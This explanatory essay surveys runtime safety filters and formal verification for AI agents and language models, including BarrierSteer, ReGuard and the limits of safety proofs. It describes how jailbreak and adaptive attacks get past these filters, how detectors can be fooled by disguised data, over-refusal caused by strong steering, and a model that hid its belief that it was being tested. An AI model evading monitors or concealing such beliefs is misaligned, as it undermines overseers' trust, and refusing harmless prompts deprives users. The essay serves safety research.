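A program can check a spending limit exactly, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement. *What Can Be Enforced?* separates the two cases. A gate can enforce any rule whose violations it can recognise from the agent's actions so far, provided it has correct answers to the rule's factual questions. If those answers come from a fallible detector, the guarantee is only statistical.

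*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the errors of such detectors combine. In its example, an agent removes sensitive information from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. A detector gives a 90 per cent chance that A is sensitive and a 20 per cent chance that B is. The tool that removes sensitive information fails 10 per cent of the time.

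If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

But the events may not be independent. The tool might fail only on files like A, in which case sensitive data from A survives 10 per cent of the time instead of 9. If those failures also occur only when B is harmless, the risks add up to 30 per cent, the highest figure that any relationship between the events can produce. With a limit of 30 per cent, a gate that assumes independence would allow the email, while one that uses the worst case would block it.

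The number of combinations doubles with each new fact, so an exact calculation soon takes too long. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only single facts and pairs of facts, which gives an answer that is never below the true worst case. On two sets of recorded agent actions, their method caught every case where the worst-case risk was above the limit, with few or no false alarms. It averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per case. A method that assumed the facts were independent missed 30 to 40 per cent of such cases on one of the sets.

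These figures show that the approximation is accurate, but not how many real leaks it would prevent. The researchers assigned the detector probabilities at random and treated the result of the exact worst-case calculation as the right answer. They also left out the more complicated cases, where that calculation was infeasible.

Engineers would estimate each detector's error rate from tests on labelled examples. The proof then assumes that attackers can't raise that rate. This is a strong assumption, because someone who wants to steal data has good reason to disguise it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest giving the detectors only trusted input or training them to resist disguises, but their paper doesn't address whether this works.

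The worst case also becomes uninformative over long tasks. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5 per cent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that the result is sensitive is 100 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the files are independent. At 100 per cent, the gate would have to block the result or ask a person. The method also needs a rule for how each command passes on sensitive information. Engineers can write one for copying a file, but not for every script an agent might invent.

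### Checking plans and records

Many safety rules concern the order of events, such as getting confirmation before deleting anything. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually". *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang et al., 2025) used it to evaluate agents that control simulated household robots, checking whether each model understood the safety rules, whether its plans obeyed them, and whether the robot's actions obeyed them.

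The models did worse as the tests came closer to physical action. GPT-5.5's plans were safe 89.9 per cent of the time and its runs only 67.3 per cent, though the runs used a different simulator. A robot following a safe plan can still put a phone down too close to water. Formal checks caught far more unsafe runs than a language model acting as judge, which missed nearly 83 per cent of them. When an agent revised its plan in response to feedback, the formal checks raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points and the judge raised it by 5.2.

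Zhan and colleagues state that SENTINEL finds violations but does not guarantee their absence. It runs each task five times and checks every branch that appears. If all five runs are safe, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A full proof would have to cover every possible run, which Zhan and colleagues consider infeasible for realistic homes.

A gate that only permits or blocks actions also can't enforce some of these rules. One rule requires the agent to eventually turn off the stove if it is on. An agent that leaves the stove on hasn't broken the rule at any given moment, because it could still turn it off later. Blocking the agent's next action wouldn't turn the stove off either. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves a similar limit for a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. Enforcing such rules takes something that can act, like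 the backup controllers described earlier.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that checking an agent's record depends as much on what the record contains as on how expressive the formal language is. If the record doesn't show whether an address came from the user or from a web page, no formula can check whether the agent broke a rule against sending data to addresses from untrusted pages.

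Someone also has to write the formulas. *Soteria* (2026) has a language model draft the rules for each tool and for the task as a whole. The system then verifies the agent's plan against these rules and blocks any call that breaks one. After a block, the agent can use the verified plan to continue. This could make formal checks much less work to set up, but the drafts need careful review because a solver would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. When Zhan and colleagues had nine models translate household safety rules into temporal logic, even the best produced an equivalent formula only 84.5 per cent of the time.

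## Barrier methods inside language models

The shields on tool calls treat the language model as a black box. When the harm lies in the text itself, as with instructions for making a weapon, there may be no tool call to block. Some researchers therefore apply barrier functions to the model's internal state while it generates text.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, or activation. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, the list has 1,536 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions. The point moves as the text grows. If harmful text comes from certain regions of that space, a filter could keep the point out of them, as the car's filter keeps the car out of combinations of distance and speed from which it can't stop in time.

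### Learning the boundary

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learned the harmful regions from examples, because no formula like v²/(2a) describes them. To train their filter, BarrierSteer, they used 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, disguised by nine known attack methods. They collected each model's answers, and a separate language model labelled every answer safe or unsafe. All the tokens in an answer received the same label, so even a harmless opening word counts as unsafe if the answer later turns harmful. This gave about 2.75 million labelled hidden states for each model, all from layer 20.

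Tran and colleagues then trained four small neural networks, b₁ to b₄. For a safe state all four should give a value of zero or more, and for an unsafe state at least one should be clearly negative. BarrierSteer merges them into a single barrier:

B = −(1/κ) × ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + e^(−κb₃) + e^(−κb₄))

B is always lower than the smallest of the four values, so if B is at least zero, all four are too. With κ = 100, B is at most 0.014 below the smallest value.

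### One correction per token

Let h(t) be the hidden state at token t. Left alone, the state moves by u₀ = h(t) − h(t−1). If any of the four networks gives a negative value at h(t), BarrierSteer solves the same kind of problem as the car's filter:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to ∇B·u ≥ −αB

Here ∇B is the gradient, which points in the direction B rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the steering. With only one constraint, a short formula gives the solution, which is u₀ plus just enough of ∇B to satisfy the inequality. The model then continues from h(t−1) + u.

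Suppose that B changes at a constant rate along one direction, was 0.5 at the previous token, and would fall to −0.1 with the model's own step. With α = 0.1, the inequality requires B to rise by at least 0.01 from its previous value, so the correction cancels the fall and leaves B at 0.51. But if B was −0.3 and would fall to −0.4, it only has to rise by 0.04, to −0.26, which is still unsafe. Tran and colleagues confirm that a single correction need not bring the state inside the learned safe set.

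BarrierSteer's theorem follows the same argument as for the car and assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the filter commands. In a real model, the filter controls only the current state. The next state depends on which token the model generates and how the network processes it, so BarrierSteer has to repeat its check at every token.

### Nine known attacks and a tenth

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 other HarmBench requests with the same nine attack methods. They also used an adaptive attack, not included in the training data, which searches for a successful prompt while the defence is running. SaP, the closest earlier method, uses flat boundaries and a slower search for each correction. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

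| Model | Nine known attacks, no defence | With SaP | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | With BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 24.8 |

The barrier greatly reduces the success of known attacks and adds little time. Generating one set of answers with Qwen took 39 seconds with the barrier, compared with 35 without a defence and 102 with SaP. The barrier does more than detect danger. When Tran and colleagues used Gemma's barrier only to trigger a fixed correction, known attacks still succeeded 12.5 or 18.2 per cent of the time, depending on the correction.

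Gemma's results also show that a perfect score on known attacks can be a poor guide to new ones. The barrier stopped every attack of the nine known types but let through more than half of the adaptive ones. Even the scores on known attacks depend on one judge, because the language model that labelled the training answers also decided which attacks had succeeded. Any kind of harm that this model overlooks would be missing from both the barrier's training and the results.

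Stronger steering made Qwen refuse more harmless prompts. It refused 27.6 per cent of a set of them without a defence, 29.4 per cent with α = 0.01, 60.1 per cent with α = 0.1 and 76.9 per cent with α = 1. At the highest strength, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 55.7 to 37.8. Its score on school mathematics problems halved even at α = 0.01, and weaker steering did not restore it.

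Tran and colleagues say their main results use α = 0.01, but the figures for the other three models match those for α = 0.1 in their full measurements. With α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded against Gemma 73 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

Developers can add barriers for new hazards without retraining the language model. In a separate test on Qwen, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8 per cent to an average of 4.7 per cent with a single barrier, and to 0.9 per cent with all 14. But this test used α = 1, the strength at which Qwen refused most harmless prompts in the other experiment.

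### Why there is no worst-case guarantee

In an appendix, Tran and colleagues ask whether BarrierSteer provides a worst-case safety guarantee, and their answer is no. They give two reasons.

Safety data are a small sample of the vast number of possible texts and hidden states, so a boundary learned from them can be wrong anywhere the sample doesn't cover. If a kind of harm is absent from the training data, the networks may classify its hidden states as safe.

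BarrierSteer acts at layer 20 of Llama-2-7B. The model's remaining layers, about a dozen, and the choice of the next token can still turn an approved hidden state into harmful text. More training data might improve the boundary, but the theorem would still apply only to the hidden state.

### A margin of what?

If the boundary may be slightly wrong, one remedy is to stay some distance away from it. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this with a barrier Lyapunov function in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. In their idealised model, time runs through the layers of the network instead of from token to token. The filter adjusts the first token's representation, and a classifier scores the last token for toxicity.

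Let h be the threshold minus the score. An ordinary barrier keeps h at or above zero, so the score may hover just below the threshold indefinitely. Singh and colleagues choose a margin, ε, and use a function such as

V = ln(h/(h − ε))

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The filter keeps V bounded, so h can never reach ε. It also pushes h back up whenever it falls below a chosen target. With a threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and a target of 0.3, the score stays below 0.4, and the filter drives any score above 0.2 back down towards 0.2.

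The "strict safety margin" is therefore a margin on the classifier's score, so a cruel sentence has plenty of margin if the classifier scores it at 0.1. Singh and colleagues show how a margin can allow for a known error. If the filter uses a smooth copy of the classifier that never differs from the original by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the copy leaves at least 0.07 on the original. Extending this to harm would require a similar limit on the difference between the score and the actual harm, which nobody has.

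An ordinary barrier with its threshold lowered to 0.4 would also guarantee a margin of 0.1. The new method adds the push back towards the target.

Singh and colleagues tested it on a toy transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. They defined "toxicity" as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction, which put the threshold at 60 degrees and the start of the margin at about 53 degrees. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier at the original threshold.

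No trial crossed the threshold, but 1.3 per cent breached the margin, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues think this may have happened because the theorem assumes continuous correction, while the simulation corrects in steps. The filter also needed 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary barrier, and the proof sets no limit on effort. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

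### Learning from consequences

BarrierSteer and the toxicity filter both judge the text, whereas *From Refusal to Recovery* defines failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget (Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, 2026). Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation. ReGuard works in its own latent space, its internal representation of that description, so it can protect an agent without access to the agent's activations.

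ReGuard learns a value Q for each action a in each latent state z. Leaving out a discount that makes training stable,

Q(z, a) = min{margin after the action, best Q available from there}

This is the recursion from the reachability game, except that it averages over possible next outcomes instead of assuming the worst one. ReGuard learns Q by trial and error in a simulator. It allows the agent's proposed action if that action's Q is positive. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest Q, whereas most guards refuse the action without replacing it.

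One of the shopping tests shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. The cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. An unprotected agent, Llama-3.1-8B, first removed items that cost $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. That left items at $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99, with two removals left. Even the two cheapest cost $50.99 together, so the third removal had made failure unavoidable, although the agent had not yet bought anything. It finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished at $40.94.

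ReGuard and the much larger GPT-4o each met the budget in seven of eight starting carts, while Llama-3.1-8B met it in five. With so few carts, ReGuard's true success rate could be anywhere from about 47 to more than 99 per cent.

In the driving test, ReGuard steered a simulated car past obstacles using only text descriptions. It reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A controller trained in the same way but given the exact positions failed in 13.2 per cent, so some of ReGuard's failures may have been unavoidable. GPT-4o, without special training, failed in 68.2 per cent.

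Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models, and it raised the success rate of all three. A monitor trained to recognise only whether the next action would cause a failure barely helped, even when they paired it with a good recovery policy. It detected danger too late, as a reachability calculation does when its horizon is too short.

ReGuard's main weakness is its estimate of whether its fallback will work. The monitor flagged as dangerous only 56 per cent of the actions after which the fallback failed. In a Simplex system, engineers verify the backup manoeuvre beforehand, but ReGuard learns both the backup and the estimate of when it will work. The exact value function would give a guarantee under its assumptions, but ReGuard has only an approximation, and learning it requires a simulator that reports harm reliably. Such simulators exist for cars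 and shopping carts, but not for many of the tasks people give agents.

### The inequality and the set

For BarrierSteer and the toxicity filter, the researchers proved the inequality but learned the set it protects, or took it from a classifier. For BarrierSteer, we can divide the risk into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm and B < 0) + P(harm and B ≥ 0)

The theorem helps with harm that occurs while B is negative. Even a filter that eliminated all of that harm would leave the harm that occurs while B is at or above zero, and only measurement can show how large that is. The car has no collisions while its barrier is at or above zero, as long as the brakes deliver the assumed deceleration, because the designer derived the barrier from the definition of a collision. The neural barriers in the section on adaptation were also learned from examples, but a solver then checked them against equations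 and a stated set of unsafe states, whereas nobody has an equation for harmful text that a solver could use.

Steering could increase the remaining risk. It searches for a nearby state that the classifier accepts, but the classifier was trained only on states the model reached without steering. A corrected state might satisfy the classifier and still lead to the same harmful answer. In BarrierSteer, the judge evaluated the finished text rather than the hidden state, so the results suggest that this was rare for the known attacks.

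### Reducing harm without a guarantee

The results suggest that filters like these prevent harm even when nobody can prove that they do. BarrierSteer cut the success rate of the adaptive attack on Ministral from 74 to 19.6 per cent, and a developer who waited for a perfect definition of harmful text would go without that protection. BarrierSteer is well worth having as one layer among several if the model remains useful.

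The value of the reduction depends on who is making the requests. The average matters most for ordinary users who occasionally make a harmful request without meaning to, but an attacker can choose the requests and try again. If each harmful request independently has a 19.6 per cent chance of success, ten requests give an attacker an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Tran and colleagues warn that low attack rates can give users a false sense of security.

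Developers may come to rely more on activations anyway. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Researchers can now translate activations into readable sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. They trained the tool to write descriptions from which a second model could reconstruct the activation, which does not directly reward it for being truthful. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect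 activations directly.

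## What a safety proof leaves to be assumed

Every proof about the car depends on measured numbers. In the adaptive braking example, engineers assumed that full braking always gives at least 3 m/s², so at 20 m/s the filter kept the car at least 66.7 metres from an obstacle. The 3 m/s² figure came from brake tests, and the laws of motion came from experiments. A critic can object that the guarantee is therefore still empirical, and that the proof only moves the uncertainty from the conclusion to the assumptions.

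As far as probabilities go, the objection is correct. If the proof is valid, the car can hit the obstacle only when an assumption is false, so

P(collision) ≤ P(at least one assumption is false)

and the proof does nothing to reduce the right-hand side. Suppose 3,000 independent brake tests all gave at least 3 m/s², and the engineers are certain of everything else. By the rule of three, the brakes could still fall short in one stop in 1,000, so the evidence doesn't rule out a collision in one emergency in 1,000. Testing the whole car in 3,000 emergencies without a collision would support the same figure.

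*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader version of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggests that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics next changes. This matters little for cars, since relativity replaced Newton's mechanics without noticeably changing stopping distances. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise consider current physics completely accurate in some domains. But they accept that even perfect physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured. For cars, road grip has to be measured in the same way.

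### Why moving the uncertainty can help

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the objection applies to every safety strategy, because all of them rely on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. A model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

A single assumed lower limit on braking covers all speeds, distances and drivers. Engineers can measure braking on a test track without staging emergencies, and a regulator who knows about icy bridges can dispute the limit. Brakes also wear slowly, and the car can compare its measured braking with the assumed limit after each hard stop.

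The benefit is largest when the driver is a learning system, because the proof still holds after the driver is updated. After ten updates, the 3,000 brake tests remain valid, while testing all 11 versions directly would take 33,000 emergencies in total.

### Ice

Now suppose the road is icy and full braking gives only 2.5 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car needs

20²/(2 × 2.5) = 80 metres

Although every step of the proof was valid, the filter may let the car get as close as 66.7 metres before it brakes fully, and the car then reaches the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

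A monitor could prevent this crash only by detecting the ice while the car is still at least 80 metres away. That is difficult because driving at a steady speed reveals little about the tyres' grip until the car brakes. A thermometer would give an earlier warning, but the designer would then be assuming that temperature predicts grip.

The reply is also weak because a model makes explicit only the assumptions its designer thought of. For example, the braking proof also assumes that the obstacle doesn't move towards the car, and a designer who never considered oncoming traffic would not have listed that assumption.

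The driver's behavior can also make an assumption false. Repeated hard braking heats the brakes and can weaken them, so a learning driver that adopts a jerky style might reduce the deceleration they can deliver to below 3 m/s². The proof holds for any driver only if the brakes can deliver 3 m/s² however the car is driven.

Moving uncertainty from the conclusion to the assumptions helps only if the assumptions are easier to check. Testing a car's brakes, for example, is much easier than testing the whole car in traffic. But the safe set for the filters on harmful text came from labelled examples, so whether the set is right is about as uncertain as whether the text is harmless.

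*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software testing tool, separates four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each step between them can introduce errors. For a controlled machine, we can sort these errors into four gaps, which engineers narrow in different ways.

### The model and the world

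The usual way to narrow this gap is to make the model allow for more possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, but a designer can specify a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them.

Assuming a larger set of possible pedestrian movements makes the proof cover more cases, but it also makes the car less useful. If pedestrians may step out when the car is only a metre away, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² must pass them at no more than 2.4 m/s. If they may step out at any distance, it can't pass anyone. Assuming that nobody steps out less than 20 metres ahead allows almost 11 m/s, but a child chasing a ball may run out closer than that.

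The designer can also include doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a safety proof covering n steps should give a confidence of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ten steps a second and ε at one in a million, this comes to 96.5 per cent for an hour of driving and 2.7 per cent for 100 hours. The proof therefore gives almost no assurance over 100 hours unless the designer has much better evidence for the model, which proving more theorems can't provide. A crash isn't necessarily likely, though, because a wrong model often does no harm.

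A false assumption can sometimes be caught during operation. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes monitors that check whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model. But *Science of Safe AI* points out that such monitors usually have no access to the true answer while the system is running. A mismatch may also become visible too late, as in the icy road example.

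### The specification and what people want

A proof can be correct and its model accurate, and the system can still do damage that the specification doesn't mention. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem that uses AI agents to verify open-source libraries. Many of these libraries come with fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem stating that the program doesn't crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, and an agent then proves it.

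Suppose a library lets other programs read a file in pieces. When a program asks for some bytes, the library mistakenly checks the request against the size of the whole file instead of the number of bytes left. With a 64-byte file, a program that asks for 40 bytes gets the right ones. If it asks for another 40, the library should return the remaining 24, but it copies 40, reading 16 bytes of memory past the end of the file. The harness used in the proof reads only once, so the theorem is true and the proof is valid, but any ordinary program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

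Lim and colleagues propose replacing these harnesses with ones that can make every legal sequence of calls, so that an attempt to prove the new theorem would expose the bug. They have built such harnesses for 29 libraries, using agents to work out the legal sequences from code and documentation, and then checked the results by hand. A mistake in working out which sequences are legal could still leave one out. The new theorems are also harder to prove because the sequences can be arbitrarily long.

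Unlike "never reads beyond the end of the file", many requirements are imprecise and may depend on the setting. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

Designers can sometimes avoid defining a difficult word by proving something stricter. Instead of defining "confidential", they can forbid an agent to send any file outside the company. The proof then covers every confidential file, whatever the word means, but the agent can no longer send an invoice. Rules broad enough to cover every kind of harm this way would forbid most of a general assistant's useful work. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications on a scale whose top level encodes everything people might want in every context. They recognise that specifications become harder to write as a system's tasks become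 more open-ended.

### The sensors and the true state

If engineers can bound the errors in the car's measured distance and speed, they can add a margin for them, as with the quadcopter's uncertain position. Suppose the speed reading is accurate to within 0.5 m/s and the distance reading to within 2 metres. When the car measures its speed as 20 m/s, its true speed may be as high as 20.5 m/s, and it would then need 70 metres to stop. Adding 2 metres for the distance error gives 72 metres, compared with 66.7 metres for perfect sensors.

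This doesn't help if a camera fails to recognise the obstacle at all. The error then has no limit, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a child. *Science of Safe AI* lists learned vision systems among the parts of a controller that are hard to verify formally.

A second sensor can help. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in conditions that blind both, such as heavy spray, both miss at least one obstacle in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the sensors fail together, which takes a great deal of testing because joint failures are rare. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which argues strongly for proofs, lists provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems.

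### The design and the machine

A proof about an algorithm covers a machine only if the machine carries out that algorithm. Programmers make mistakes, compilers can mistranslate code, and computers round numbers that the mathematics treats as exact. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) tells assessors to judge a formal proof partly by how closely the verified model matches the system as built.

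Researchers have narrowed this gap a great deal. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. Their theorem covers the compiled file that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler could not invalidate it. It implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world", apart from certain listed errors. The theorem holds however eight processor cores interleave their work, and even if the power is cut at any moment.

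The proof still relies on a model of the hardware, and the theorem may not apply to a real chip that behaves differently. For the processor cores, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official formal description of RISC-V, an open processor design, and found a bug in that description. They wrote their own models of the memory and devices. The theorem limits what the system may output, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will output anything, and it doesn't rule out leaks of data from one program to another.

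Anyone who relies on a proof also needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them. Ammann raises this problem for regulators and for companies that build on each other's verified components. They can compare a file with the verified version byte by byte, but checking that a chip has no manufacturing defect or hidden alteration is much harder.

Verified software can be very robust despite these gaps. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which components such as the verified seL4 operating system kernel withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, including on a manned helicopter.

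### Guarantees for general AI

The four gaps are narrow for a file reader and wider for a car. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can narrow them enough for AI systems that do almost any kind of work.

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI systems to run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI systems would turn those methods into ordinary programs with proofs. Secure hardware would run nothing else. The argument relies on the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that a short program can check a proof that took enormous effort to find. They mention one checker with only 300 lines of code.

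They go further and call this the only path to controllable general AI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every world satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

For a computer with a finite number of states and exactly known rules, if no proof of safety exists, a violation is possible. In the physical world, a proof may be missing only because we know too little. The axioms leave many facts open, and the violation may occur only in some other world that also fits them. In the sweep example, nobody could prove the command safe while world B remained possible, but the real world might still have been world A.

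Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less. Their guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm, calculated over many possible models and specifications, and the AI system can remain a black box if a verifier checks its output. They respond to doubts that anyone can model the world accurately enough by arguing that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

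That inference is weaker than it looks. To cause harm deliberately, an AI only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every action the AI might take. The AI could therefore have a model that is good enough to cause harm but too incomplete to support the proof.

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one of several safety methods, but argues that its advocates claim too much. One reason is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds also says of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," because they still have to convince people that their model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on working out directly what could go wrong.

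The objection about size applies strongly to verifying a neural network itself, but much less to a shield or a gate, which checks actions and needs no theorem about the network. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid the objection because they expect ordinary programs to replace the network. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs will match machine learning at the tasks it does best. If the programs can't, companies will have good reason to keep using networks, and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would depend on hardware and laws that stop them.

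The sharpest disagreement is over what to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine biochemical design AIs that produce a molecule only if it is provably safe for humans, and synthesis machines that require a proof of safety before they make any DNA. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

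Hatfield-Dodds is right about this example. It is far more realistic to prove that a machine never makes any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, because that proof concerns only the machine and the list. Such a proof would be useful, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a new pathogen. Proofs seem most promising where the harm can be defined exactly, as with unauthorised access to a computer, which Tegmark and Omohundro also propose as an early target.

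### A programme that changed course

The largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a programme launched by Dalrymple and run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

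Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a strand of machine-learning research because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models would probably soon acquire the abilities the research was meant to develop. According to Ammann, who has since become programme director, the £18 million set aside for the research went to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity.

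ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a £59 million programme, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. According to the page, rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

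ARIA's programme has moved its main demonstration to the field where models and specifications are easiest to make exact, and it has not yet tested the more ambitious claim that guarantees are possible for physical systems. The move doesn't show that such guarantees are impossible. ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices.

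### Cheaper proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the creation of proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering a method, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving that it meets the specification. They called the last two the really hard ones. Lim and colleagues report that the seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify, which supports this view. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) also attributes the slow spread of verified software mainly to the need to write proofs by hand.

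AI agents have since removed much of that work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days to verify xv6, including the time to build their framework. Claude Code agents helped write the proof, which has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the operating system. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. If both researchers worked full time, the effort came to about seven person-months. The comparison with seL4 is rough because the kernels and their theorems differ, but those differences can't easily explain such a large reduction in effort. OSS-Verify has applied AI-written proofs to 239 harnesses across 123 libraries, and found hundreds of bugs in the process.

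Writing proofs still takes work. *Vero* (2026) tested whether agents could build whole verified software projects. GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, but agents that scored well on individual specifications often left the whole project unfinished. Some were still writing proofs when their time ran out. More computing time and stronger models seem likely to reduce this obstacle.

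Specifications have improved less. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents fixed real software faults and wrote machine-checked proofs for their fixes. Asking an agent to write its own specification first did not help, but giving it a correct one raised the success rate from 85.0 per cent to between 94.0 and 96.2 per cent, depending on the verification system. Part of the gain came from revealing which functions needed attention. Beyond that, a correct specification added an average of 6.9 percentage points.

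A specification can also miss part of what a published standard requires. Agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) built a large collection of verified security software. One program violated the standard by transposing a step when it derived a cryptographic key. No proof failed, because the standard did not exist in a form the prover could read. Standard test cases, trials with other software and human review caught the errors that the proofs missed. The paper suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications, so that a proof would fail when a program contains such a mistake.

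AI can also help write specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) uses an agent to write and repair formal specifications for C programs, and it made them more complete while keeping them precise. But an agent that works from existing code may copy the code's mistakes into the specification. In the file-reading example, it might write a specification that requires the library to check the size of the whole file.

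Models have the same difficulty. *Specula* (2026) found that AI-written models of software often leave out important behaviour and include states that the real system never reaches. Agents also tend to model the textbook version of a well-known protocol, even where the program deliberately departs from it. An agent can read every line of the software it is modelling, but it can't inspect the grip of a road that directly.

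Making proofs easier to produce does help indirectly with models and specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the fault in the official processor description while trying to prove something about it, and failed proofs can reveal a bad specification in the same way. When each proof takes little work, engineers can also try many assumptions and see which ones matter. An agent could quickly redo the car's proof for braking of 2.5 m/s² and report that the car needs 80 metres to stop. Someone still has to test the brakes on ice to find out whether 2.5 is low enough.
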